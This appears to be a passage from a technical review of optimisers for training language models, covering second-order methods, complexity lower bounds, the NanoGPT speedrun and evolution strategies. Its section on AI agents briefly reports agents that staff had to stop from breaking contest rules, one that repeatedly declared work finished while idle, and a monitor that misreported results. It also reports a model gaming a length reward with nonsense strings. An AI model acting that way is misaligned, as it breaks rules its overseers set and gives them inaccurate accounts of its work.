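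They prove that this can reverse the ranking of two perfectly tuned methods. The proof uses two weights, one in a steep, noiseless direction and one in a flat, noisy direction. With one example per batch, there are many steps. Gradient descent can use a step size so small that noise barely moves the flat weight, because the steep weight still converges quickly. Newton's method reduces both errors at the same rate, so any setting that fixes the steep weight in time also lets noise disturb the flat one. With all the examples in one batch, there is only one step and little noise. Newton's method can correct both weights in that step, but gradient descent has no single step size that suits both.

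Dang and colleagues trained small language models on 1.7 billion tokens, retuning each optimiser at every batch size, and found that rankings also changed with batch size. SOAP was best from 128,000 to about a million tokens per batch, by up to 0.012 in loss. At two million it fell behind Muon and trailed Shampoo by 0.021. The theory explains why such reversals can happen, but it doesn't predict this one, since all three optimisers are matrix-based. Abreu and colleagues found SOAP ahead of Muon even at much larger batches, so the batch size at which rankings change must depend on other details of the training.

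A further experiment suggests that relatively few directions account for much of the loss added by large batches. Dang and colleagues took checkpoints from a Muon run with batches of 128,000 tokens and continued training with batches 16 times larger, which raised the loss. They then kept the small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest directions out of about 85 million. For branches that started in roughly the first three-quarters of the run, this removed 35 to 59.5 per cent of the added loss over the next 134 million tokens. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the added loss by at most 3 per cent. The benefit disappeared near the end of training, when the learning rate had fallen. A practical optimiser might therefore need accurate curvature in only a few hundred directions, though it would have to find them without much computation.

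Even at large batches, plain Gauss-Newton may not be the best use of curvature. *Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares how the two methods choose a step size for each direction. Gauss-Newton is optimal for linear regression if the optimiser works along the right axes, but Adam's scaling can be better when the axes are badly chosen, or on a non-convex version of logistic regression. *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* (2024) reports that, in networks whose special structure makes exact Gauss-Newton practical to compute, models trained with it did worse on new data than models trained with first-order methods. This is less of a concern for Abreu and colleagues' results, because they measured loss on validation text. But they tested only the plain inverse of G and acknowledge that there may be better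 ways to use G, so even another second-order method might need fewer than their 54 steps.

### Lower bounds without noise

A lower bound covers a class of methods, including ones nobody has tried. Theorists usually treat the loss as a black box, called an oracle. The algorithm submits a set of weights, and the oracle returns the derivatives at those weights up to order p, where p = 1 means the gradient and p = 2 adds the Hessian. Theorists count these queries and ignore the arithmetic between them. Finding the lowest possible loss is intractable in general, so the usual goal is a point where the length of the gradient is at most some small number ε.

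Gradient descent takes about ε⁻² steps to bring the gradient's length below ε. If the curvature is bounded, the slope at the current point is a reliable guide over a distance proportional to the gradient's length. While that length is above ε, each step lowers the loss by at least a constant times ε × ε. The loss can only fall by a limited amount in total, so there are at most about ε⁻² such steps. An approximation that uses p derivatives is reliable over a longer distance, about ε^(1/p), so each step lowers the loss by about ε × ε^(1/p) and the number of steps falls to about ε^(−(p+1)/p).

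*Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) proves that no algorithm in a broad class can improve on this exponent in the worst case. The result holds even for algorithms that use derivatives of every order, provided the only guarantee is that the p-th derivative changes at a limited rate. The paper also calls full access to third derivatives "generally impractical". For a model with a billion weights, the table of third derivatives would have 10²⁷ entries.

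Algorithms that compute only gradients can also benefit when higher derivatives are well behaved. *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness* (Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) reviews the known limits for deterministic algorithms on problems with many weights. These are ε^(−7/4) queries if the curvature changes at a limited rate and ε^(−5/3) if the third derivatives do too, and existing methods match both up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, the limits come to about 3,200 and 2,200 queries, compared with 10,000 for plain gradient descent.

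Zhou and colleagues also construct a gradient-only algorithm with the better exponent (p+1)/p, but the number of gradients it needs grows with the number of weights. For p = 2, one term in their bound is the number of weights, so a model with a billion weights could need on the order of a billion gradients. Gradients can therefore replace higher derivatives, but this takes too many gradients to be useful for large models.

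### Lower bounds with noise

In practice the derivatives are estimated from random batches, and the noise changes the result substantially. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues proved in *Second-Order Information in Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2020) that noisy second derivatives improve the exponent, but that higher derivatives can't improve it further. The table gives the rates and their values at ε = 0.01, with every constant set to 1.

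| Derivatives available | Queries without noise | Queries with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | ε⁻² = 10,000 | ε⁻⁴ = 100 million |
| Up to the second | ε^(−3/2) = 1,000 | ε⁻³ = 1 million |
| Up to the third | ε^(−4/3) ≈ 460 | ε⁻³ = 1 million |
| Up to a very high order | close to ε⁻¹ = 100 | ε⁻³ = 1 million |

A rough calculation shows where the noisy rates come from. Suppose the gradient from a single example is typically off by about 1. Averaging n examples reduces the error to 1/√n, so an accuracy of 0.01 takes 10,000 examples per step. Gradient descent needs 10,000 steps, so it uses 100 million examples. Even a method that uses very many derivatives, which could finish in 100 steps, would need a million.

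By the same calculation, a second-order method would need 1,000 × 10,000, or 10 million. Arjevani and colleagues reduce this to a million by reusing earlier estimates. After a short step, the new gradient equals the old one plus a small change, which is roughly the Hessian times the step. Estimating that change accurately takes far fewer examples than estimating the whole gradient again. Their algorithm needs only Hessian-vector products, each of which often takes about as much computation as a gradient.

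The lower bound of ε⁻³ rests on several assumptions:

- The loss starts a limited distance above its minimum, and each of its first p derivatives changes at a limited rate.
- The noisy derivatives are correct on average and have limited variance, and ε is small compared with the noise in the gradient.
- The number of weights is unrestricted, so the proof can choose as many as it needs.
- The algorithm is "zero-respecting", which means that it never moves a weight until some derivative has shown that the weight matters.

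Gradient descent satisfies the last condition, but Muon doesn't strictly satisfy it, because orthonormalising a matrix can turn a zero entry into a non-zero one. Arjevani and colleagues believe that known techniques would extend the result to general randomised algorithms, but they don't prove this.

The proof uses a loss function structured like a chain, in which each weight has no visible effect until the previous one has moved. The noise hides the next link most of the time. At ε = 0.01, with the constants set to 1, the chain has on the order of 100 links, and uncovering each takes on the order of 10,000 queries. Knowing more derivatives at the current point doesn't help, because the noise hides the next link in all of them.

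This bound limits the number of noisy queries, which correspond to training examples or tokens. It doesn't limit the number of steps in the same way, because an algorithm can average many queries made at one point. Arjevani and colleagues' two algorithms both need about ε⁻³ queries, but the one based on gradient steps takes about ε⁻² steps, while the Newton-type one takes about ε^(−3/2). At ε = 0.01, both need about a million queries, but the first takes about 10,000 steps and the second about 1,000. Abreu and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice, with far fewer steps at huge batches but only slightly fewer tokens at moderate ones.

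Second derivatives may not be necessary for the ε⁻³ rate. Under somewhat different assumptions, an algorithm can reach it with gradients alone by computing them at two points on the same random examples. Much of the noise then cancels, so the algorithm can estimate the change in the gradient directly. This is easy when training a neural network, because the program only has to run the same batch through two versions of the weights. In this theory, the case for second-order methods with noisy data is therefore weaker than it appears from the table.

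### Worst cases and real networks

These theorems prove that at least one loss function is this hard, but not how hard a language model's loss is. Easier functions can take far fewer queries. On a quadratic loss with a known Hessian and the noise level used above, an algorithm can average 10,000 gradients at its starting point and take one Newton step. The gradient at the new point then equals the error in the average, which is about 0.01. This takes 10,000 queries, a hundredth of the worst-case minimum, because a quadratic has no hidden links to uncover.

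In the theorems, success also means reaching a small gradient, whereas developers want a low loss. The first doesn't guarantee the second, so a method could reach the target gradient early and still be a poor way to train a language model. If the loss has a curvature of 0.0001 along one weight, and that weight is 100 units from its best value, the slope is only 0.01 but the weight adds 0.5 to the loss. That is more than ten times the gap in loss between Adam and SOAP in Frans and colleagues' experiment.

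Real networks don't satisfy all the assumptions either. In the one-weight example, the curvature 6w² − 2 grows without limit as w grows, and products of weights in deep networks have the same effect. This weakens the guarantees for particular algorithms more than it weakens the lower bounds, since allowing more kinds of function cannot make the worst case easier. The bounds concern exponents, so they don't rule out better constants. An optimiser that needed ten times fewer tokens at every ε would be a large practical advance and wouldn't contradict any of them.

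Much simpler models may describe real training better. Lang (2026), in *Kempner Institute Co-Director's ICML Plenary Showcases Broad Science-of-Pretraining Effort*, reports that Kakade and others at Harvard's Kempner Institute found that a solvable quadratic model predicts critical batch sizes and the effects of learning rate and momentum in real pretraining runs. Kakade, who also worked on the Gauss-Newton study, describes the older theory's bounds as "reassuring, but rarely predictive". The report is the institute's own publicity, but it is consistent with Dang and colleagues' use of a quadratic model to explain why rankings change.

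If the loss is close to quadratic around the current weights, third and higher derivatives add little there, which is a much simpler argument against using them than Arjevani and colleagues' theorem. But the quadratic forecasts concern existing optimisers, which take fairly short steps. The Gauss-Newton runs needed a line search to stay stable, which suggests that their steps were already long enough to leave the region where the quadratic approximation holds. Higher-order information would be most useful for steps of that length, but Abreu and colleagues' experiments left out the part of it that comes from the model itself.

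## The NanoGPT optimiser benchmark and automated search

Lower bounds and oracle experiments suggest how far optimisers could improve in principle. A public contest that began in 2024 provides evidence of how fast practical optimisers are improving. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, and they publish the code for each record.

### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

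The contest grew out of a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the smallest version (124 million weights) of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. On eight H100 chips, the program took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Keller Jordan, who introduced Muon, invited others to reach the same loss faster. Under the rules in the contest's repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*, entrants can change the architecture, the optimiser, the batch size and the code, but not the text. If they change anything that affects learning, they must repeat the run enough times to show that the average loss is 3.28 or lower.

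METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. By then the record time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In May, djdumpling (2026) reported a record of 81.2 seconds in *modded nanoGPT WR*. In June, Wang (2026) credited Recursive_SI, a project that uses AI to develop AI, with cutting the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

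### The optimiser's share of the gain

The repository's list of records up to October 2025 gives a rough way to separate the causes. Over that period, training time fell from 45 to 2.345 minutes, a speed-up of about 19 times. Switching to Muon cut it from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a speed-up of 1.26 times and only the fifth largest on the list. The larger ones came mostly from changes to architecture and code. For example, switching to FlexAttention, a then newly released tool for running attention efficiently, cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes.

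Three later records also consisted mainly of changes to Muon's update. Multiplying the four speed-ups gives 1.42, leaving a factor of about 13.5 for everything else. Dividing Muon's computation among the chips gave a further speed-up of 1.16 times, but this improved the code rather than the update itself. These figures probably understate the optimiser's role, because many records combine several changes, some of the other records include better learning rates or schedules, and Muon may have made later changes possible.

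Most of the speed-up came from learning more from each token, through a combination of architecture, optimiser and tuning, rather than from faster code. By October 2025 the model needed 0.73 billion tokens, about 14 times fewer than Karpathy's program, while the time per token had fallen by a factor of just 1.4.

METR also sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Techniques imported from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later ones were inventions. The sorting reflects one analyst's judgement, with help from an AI model, but it suggests that much of the early progress came from catching up with published research. The speed of that progress is therefore weak evidence about how much improvement was still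 possible at the research frontier.

### A track for optimisers alone

Track 3, a newer part of the contest, isolates the optimiser by fixing the model, data and batch size. Entrants can change only the optimiser, its settings and schedules, and the initial weights, and whoever reaches the target in the fewest steps wins. Every step processes 524,288 tokens, so taking fewer steps also means using fewer tokens. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses the track to test AI agents, calls methods with slow steps "valid and desirable".

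*Leaderboard*, a table that one group kept for its own agents, lists the starting baselines from April 2026 as 5,625 steps for AdamW and 3,500 for Muon. The Hyperball study by Wen and colleagues gives results for several optimisers with fixed weight lengths, and *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) adds a variant of Muon called HyMUON.

| Optimiser | Steps | Source |
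|---|---|---|
| AdamW, April baseline | 5,625 | *Leaderboard* |
| Adam with Hyperball | 4,875 | Wen and colleagues |
| Muon, April baseline | 3,500 | *Leaderboard* |
| Muon, tuned by June | 3,325 | *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* |
| Muon with Hyperball | 3,325 | Wen and colleagues |
| Muon, tuned by October | 3,250 | *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* |
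| NorMuon with Hyperball | 3,250 | Wen and colleagues |
| HyMUON | 3,200 | *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* |
| KL-SOAP with Hyperball | 3,125 | Wen and colleagues |

In the April baselines, Muon is 1.61 times as fast as AdamW, measured in steps. When Muon and Adam both use Hyperball, the ratio is 1.47, which slightly overstates Muon's advantage because the Adam runs finished at a lower loss (3.2741, compared with 3.2782 for Muon). The true ratio is therefore not far from the maximum of 1.4 that Wen, Hall and colleagues found after careful tuning.

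Muon's step count fell by 7 per cent in about six months, from 3,500 to 3,250, without any change to its update rule. Some of the reduction came from tuning and the rest from the contest's statistical rule. To rule out luck, an entrant with a single run must reach a loss below 3.275, but the ten runs behind the October baseline averaged 3.2787, and a higher loss takes fewer steps to reach. By comparison, HyMUON's new update rule saved 50 steps, or 1.5 per cent.

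Hyperball's advantage also shrinks against a publicly tuned baseline. Wen and colleagues reported gains equivalent to 20 to 30 per cent in tokens outside Track 3. On Track 3, they compared two versions of NorMuon, which extends Muon by evening out the typical update size across rows. One version used Hyperball and the other used weight decay. Both took 3,250 steps, and their losses differed by only 0.0011. Contributors had worked on the weight-decay version in public, which may have left little for Hyperball to improve.

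The fastest entries combine many such changes. By mid-May 2026 the best human entry took 2,990 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later, undated page, gives the human record as 2,600 steps, 20 per cent below Muon's October baseline and less than half of AdamW's original count.

### VeLO and Lion

Researchers have also tried to find better update rules by automated search. In 2022, Luke Metz and colleagues at Google presented VeLO, which replaces the usual formula with a small neural network. The network receives statistics about each weight's recent gradients and outputs the change to that weight. Metz and colleagues wanted an optimiser with no learning rate to tune, and they trained VeLO on many kinds of small training problems, which took about 4,000 months of chip time. A year later, Fady Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on tasks from MLCommons's benchmark. They found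 that it had a setting that needed tuning for each problem, and that it lowered the training loss no faster than competing optimisers.

Lion, which Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google published in 2023, came from a search over short programs. The search software made random changes to an optimiser's code, trained small models with each version and kept the versions that worked best. After the researchers had simplified the winner, it came down to two lines:

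w ← w − η(sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Lion moves every weight by the same amount, and only the direction depends on the gradients. It stores only one number per weight. Its inventors reported that it cut computation by up to four-fifths on one image task. However, in the tuned comparison by Wen, Hall and colleagues, Lion was among the methods with an average speed-up below 1.2.

VeLO and Lion both came from searches on small problems, and their advantages shrank when others tested them elsewhere. Lion was easier to study and adopt because its search produced a readable formula, while VeLO's rule is encoded in the weights of a neural network.

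### Coding agents on the optimiser track

Recent searches use AI agents that can read papers, write code and run experiments. In 2025, the agents in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* were given the code for one speed record and had to reproduce the next, sometimes with a description of the improvement. They struggled even though these results were already known. By April 2026, METR had found four records that the contest credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. None came from a deep idea by METR's criteria, but neither did many recent human records. One of the agents discovered that a setting had not taken effect in the compiled code for months.

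In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* described a much larger search on Track 3. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and builds tools for training them, ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 for about two weeks. The two agents carried out about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips.

In the first session, Claude Code reached 3,100 steps and Codex reached 3,296. Codex improved to 3,205 after the two exchanged notes. Both got down to about 3,040 in the next continuation, but human contributors had overtaken them by then. The two agents then started from the newest human ideas, and Claude Code finished at 2,930 and Codex at 2,950, compared with the human record of 2,990.

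Claude Code's winning entry used a variant called Contra-Muon for the first 2,500 steps, and SOAP for the feed-forward layers and one of the attention matrices. It also limited how fast the weights could grow and set a minimum size for each update relative to the weights. People had already published the main techniques. The agents' contribution was to combine them and find settings that worked together, which saved 60 steps, or 2 per cent.

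Prime Intellect also ran a session in which every idea had to pass a novelty check. The two agents proposed and tested a wide range of ideas, but none improved on the baseline. A single session isn't strong evidence that better rules don't exist, but it does suggest that the agents' main strength was working through known ideas.

Access to other people's work also depended on chance, since the agents didn't reliably check for new public entries after a session had begun. Claude Code found Contra-Muon only because it downloaded the latest proposals when someone restarted it after it had stopped working.

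*NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a broader test of 153 runs with 18 models. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved the best result, 2,726 steps, after 8.7 days, having reached 3,010 in the first 24 hours of the same run. Prime Intellect calculates that Fable 5 covered 82 per cent of the distance from a baseline of 3,290 steps to the human record, and only two other models covered more than half. Agents have clearly improved since May, but the human record on this page is still better.

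### How the agents went wrong

Several of the agents' mistakes resemble those in published comparisons of optimisers. The agents didn't always retune the learning rate before judging a new method, and Prime Intellect suspects that they abandoned some good ideas as a result, such as Shampoo and SOAP in the first session. SOAP was part of both agents' best entries in the last session, so its early rejection was at least partly due to poor tuning.

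Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had fallen. Rankings can reverse late in a run, as Wen, Hall and colleagues found, so stopping early could eliminate the eventual winner. The agents also kept adding components and rarely tested whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code remove parts of its final entry one at a time and retune some settings, some parts turned out to be harmful, and the record improved by about 20 steps.

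Although the search was called "autonomous", staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to stop agents from breaking the rules or spending too long on one method. Claude Code repeatedly declared the work finished and waited for instructions, which left it idle for about 22 hours in the first session. Codex kept going but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. An agent that monitored progress reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had already reached 2,949.

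When agents choose the best of thousands of runs on one model and one validation set, some of the winner's advantage will be specific to that benchmark. Repeating the winner with new random starts guards against a lucky run, but not against overfitting to the benchmark. In *OPTScientist* (2026), after agents chose an optimiser on small proxy tasks, the researchers retrained with it in a separate program, NanoChat, for 3,000 steps of about a million tokens each, and compared it with strong baselines.

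Anthropic uses a different task to measure its models' research ability: speeding up code that trains a small language model. The company reports that the best speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Because a program can run 52 times faster and still make exactly the same weight updates, this result measures progress in programming and isn't evidence about whether a better learning rule exists.

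### What a flattening record would mean

A plateau in the records would not by itself show that optimisers were close to a floor, because the time contest has already had a plateau that ended. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (Dial, 2025) recounts that the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, after contributors had already applied a long list of improvements. It then fell by about 20 per cent in three months, and by June 2026 it was less than half its plateau value.

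A plateau could also reflect a lack of effort. In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated very roughly that each further 1 per cent improvement in the speedrun cost $2,500 in human labour. At that price, about 70 such improvements, enough to halve the time, would cost about $175,000. The price would probably rise as the time fell, but the sum is small for a research field, so progress could easily stop because contributors lose interest. The records also leave out failed attempts. djdumpling and two classmates tried dozens of changes, including new optimisers, before finding a change to the attention layers that saved 0.6 seconds.

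Gains also become harder to confirm as they shrink, because detecting a loss difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Claude Code repeated one 2,950-step entry 31 times. In the time contest, Jordan did not require repeat runs for four records in 2025 that changed only the code. Later tests showed that at least two of them, and probably all four, had an average loss of 3.281, slightly above the target. He let them stand because one of his own earlier changes had probably caused the error.

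A plateau or a new record on the small model may not hold for larger ones. Some of the time contest's gains have carried over. In January 2025, Jordan scaled up the recipe to a model with 350 million weights and cut the training time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes. That was 12 times as fast, compared with 15 times on the small model at that point. An earlier version was about 3.5 times as fast as Karpathy's program on the small model, and it trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for $233 instead of $576, which cut the cost by a factor of 2.5. Both comparisons include changes to the architecture and code as well as the optimiser, so they show only that the whole recipe kept much of its advantage at those sizes.

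Other changes behave differently as models grow. *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* (Srivastava, 2025) reports that ordinary weight decay did more harm than good in the speedrun, whereas Moonshot found that large models trained with Muon needed it. Testing only on a small model would therefore have ruled out a technique that matters at scale. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* lists the speedrun's failure to capture scale effects as a weakness, along with tricks that work only on the benchmark.

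The fixed target adds a similar bias. At 3,250 steps, the Track 3 model has read about 1.7 billion tokens, or 10 to 14 per weight, depending on whether the weight count includes both of its token tables. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that SOAP and Kron overtook Muon only at 160 tokens per weight. An optimiser whose advantage appeared that late would not stand out on Track 3. The batch size is also fixed at about half a million tokens, while the exact second-order method that Abreu and colleagues tested pulled ahead of SOAP only above four million. The record could therefore be flat even if bigger batches would still allow large gains.

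Entrants can also lower the step count without saving any time, because the time per step doesn't count. An entry that takes 2,600 steps is faster than Muon at 3,250 only if its steps take less than 25 per cent longer than Muon's. This matters for entries that use SOAP, whose steps were slower than Muon's in Frans and colleagues' experiment. NorMuon with weight decay took about 2 per cent fewer steps than the June version of Muon on Track 3, but when a contributor added NorMuon to the time contest in 2025, the record time fell by only about 0.6 per cent. The two contests use different code, so this comparison is rough.

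## Evolution strategies and training without backpropagation

Every optimiser described so far, including those that AI agents assembled, starts from a gradient computed by backpropagation. Evolution strategies work without that gradient by making small random changes to the weights, checking which changes improve the model's score, and moving the weights in those directions. Local learning rules train each part of the network with its own signal, so no gradient has to pass through all the layers. Both approaches can save memory and communication, but they usually require more arithmetic or produce a worse model.

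### Scoring perturbed copies

At each step of an evolution strategy, the program makes N copies of the model and adds different random noise to the weights of each. Copy i has the weights w + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the change. Every copy does the same task and receives a score fᵢ. The program then averages the noise, weighted by the scores, and adds the result to the weights:

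ĝ = (f₁ε₁ + … + f_Nε_N)/(Nσ)

w ← w + ηĝ

If σ is small, a copy's score is about f + σ(g·ε), where f is the original model's score, g is its gradient, and g·ε measures how far the noise points along the gradient. Multiplying each copy's score by its ε and averaging over many copies leaves σg, because the noise averages to zero and so cancels the f term. Dividing by σ then gives the gradient. Programs usually standardise the scores first by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.

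With larger σ, the method follows the gradient of a smoothed objective, the average score of all the models around w. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) notes that this gradient exists even where the score jumps. Suppose a model with one weight scores 1 if w is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so backpropagation gives no direction in which to change w. But at w = −σ, about 16 per cent of the copies have a weight above 0 and score 1, and the smoothed objective has a slope of 0.24/σ in the right direction. Evolution strategies can therefore train a model on whether its final answer was correct, or a model whose arithmetic has no useful slopes.

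Evolution strategies also need no backward pass, so the chips don't have to store every layer's intermediate results. The machines exchange only short random seeds and scores, rather than gradients as large as the model, because any machine can regenerate the noise added to a copy of the model from its seed.

In 2023, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, which applies a minimal version of this idea to language models. It tries one random direction ε per step, scores the model at w + σε and w − σε, and moves along ε in proportion to the difference between the scores. This allowed fine-tuning with little more memory than it takes to run the model. Sarkar and colleagues describe the results of MeZO and its successors as comparable to ordinary fine-tuning, while Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, say MeZO did no better than other methods.

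### Noise and the number of weights

Each copy returns a single number, but the gradient has a separate slope for every weight. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the resulting error when the score changes linearly with the weights. With d weights and N random directions, each scored with a positive and a negative step as in MeZO, the squared error of the estimate is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. For one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and 30 directions, the error is about 750 times as long as the gradient. Reducing the error to the gradient's length would take about 17 million directions.

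*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) traces the error to the noise added to each copy. In a model with d weights, this noise has one component along the gradient and d − 1 components at right angles to it, all of about the same size. Averaging over N copies preserves the movement along the gradient and shrinks the rest by a factor of √N. The update therefore moves √((d − 1)/N) times as far sideways as along the gradient, or about 15,000 times as far with seven billion weights and 30 copies.

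### Fine-tuning with 30 copies

Surprisingly, given these numbers, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of seven language models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each, using only 30 copies per step. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

Qiu and colleagues compared the method with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning. In both, the model writes answers and receives scores, and backpropagation then makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. Each method used the same total number of scored answers. The table gives the accuracies they reported, in per cent.

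| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy scored highest on all seven models using the same settings, and it usually needed less than a fifth as many evaluations to match reinforcement learning. In another test, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes raised its score by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, unless they added a penalty for drifting from the original model. When trained with the evolution strategy, it didn't do this, even without a penalty.

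Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the Countdown comparison on two of the same models and did not reproduce the evolution strategy's advantage. On the small Llama model, their evolution strategy scored 15.2 per cent, close to the original 16.8, but their GRPO scored 37.6, compared with 13.0 in the original study. On the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the evolution strategy scored 53.0 per cent and GRPO 56.4. Across both models and four tasks, GRPO was ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few points.

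Qiu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the drift penalty for each reinforcement learning run, so they didn't simply neglect the baseline. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in GRPO software, settings or evaluation could explain the disagreement. Whatever the cause, GRPO can do much better on these models than the original table shows. The original claim of a large advantage therefore seems to depend on a weak baseline, as many claims about AdamW's rivals did.

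### Forgetting and random drift

Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy damaged abilities unrelated to the new task. They trained the Qwen model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. Countdown accuracy had almost peaked after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO.

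Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, offer an explanation and a partial remedy. In directions that don't affect the score, each update is pure noise, so the weights follow a random walk. For standardised scores and a step size α, the squared length of the total change after T steps is

α²dT/N

Hoy and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, using 30 copies, a step size of 0.00075 and 100 steps per task. The formula predicts a change of length 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. They measured 87.28 and 173.00, so almost all the movement under the evolution strategy was random drift. The corresponding changes under GRPO were 1.00 and 1.84.

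The drift did less harm than its size suggests. After training on all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy and risen to 78.3 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Training for 300 steps per task instead of 100 gave the best accuracy when the model was trained on each task alone, but caused clear forgetting when it was trained on the tasks one after another.

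Stopping early is therefore one way to limit forgetting. According to the formula, using more copies should also help, but halving the drift takes four times as many copies and so four times as much scoring. Developers who need a model for only one task may not care about forgetting, but those who want to keep updating a general model do, and the low memory use also appeals most to them.

### Why so few copies can be enough

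Noise spread over billions of weights does little harm to the task score if that score depends on only a few directions. Suppose a model has a billion weights but only 100 directions noticeably affect the score. With 30 copies, the sideways movement is about 5,800 times as long as the movement along the gradient, but within those 100 directions it is only about 1.8 times as long. Hoy and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning landscapes are flat in most directions. This also explains forgetting, since a direction that is flat for Countdown may still matter for HellaSwag.

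Dailey and colleagues, from the same laboratory as most of the *Evolution Strategies at Scale* team, trained a seven-billion-weight model on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. After the early part of training, all 30 copies usually scored worse than the original model, yet averaging them improved it.

With so many weights, every copy ends up at almost the same distance from the original model. If the model is near a peak, all the copies therefore score lower by roughly the same amount, and subtracting the average score removes this shared drop. The remaining differences between copies still contain information about the gradient. The update is also much shorter than the noise added to each copy. In these experiments α was half of σ, so with 30 copies the update's random part was about a tenth as long. On a rounded peak, the drop in score from a random change grows with the square of its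 length. If the copies scored 12 points below the original model on average, the random part of the update would lower the score by only about 0.1 points, which a small movement along the gradient could easily outweigh.

Dailey and colleagues tested parts of this explanation. With σ ten times smaller, some copies did beat the original model, but training made less progress because the differences between copies were too small to stand out from the noise in the scores. Moving toward only the best of the 30 copies, with the step scaled down to the usual length, also worked less well than averaging all of them.

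*Hyper-ES* (2026), which proposes a different method, argues from theory that plain evolution strategies become "ineffective and unstable" at the scale of language models. The fine-tuning results make "ineffective" hard to defend, though the random drift gives some support to "unstable".

Fine-tuning also suits evolution strategies because the reward in reinforcement learning provides little information. If a 500-token answer receives a single score, backpropagation can't identify which tokens earned it, and its gradient is noisy too. In pretraining, backpropagation uses a separate loss for every token, whereas an evolution strategy reduces those losses to one number per copy of the model. Pretraining also starts from random weights, so the model has to learn nearly everything, and the number of directions that matter is probably much larger than in fine-tuning.

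### EGGROLL

Evolution strategies have a hardware problem as well as a statistical one. If every copy of the model has its own weights, the chip has to read or generate a new set for each copy, and it spends most of its time moving data.

EGGROLL, the method that Sarkar and colleagues introduced in November 2025, replaces the noise for each weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices, A and B. The output of a layer for input x is then

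(W + σABᵀ/√r)x = Wx + (σ/√r)A(Bᵀx)

where r is the number of columns in A and B. All the copies share the expensive multiplication by W, and each adds only a small correction. With r = 1, the noise for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix consists of 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. For models with billions of weights and large populations, this increased training throughput more than a hundredfold, up to 91 per cent of the speed of simply running the model. The comparison is with ordinary evolution strategies, not with backpropagation.

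The average of many products of these thin matrices can still change a weight matrix in every direction. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that at width 4,096, noise with r = 1 raises the variance of the estimate by only 0.098 per cent. They also construct an artificial objective on which the method moves away from the best point, though this can't happen if the objective is quadratic.

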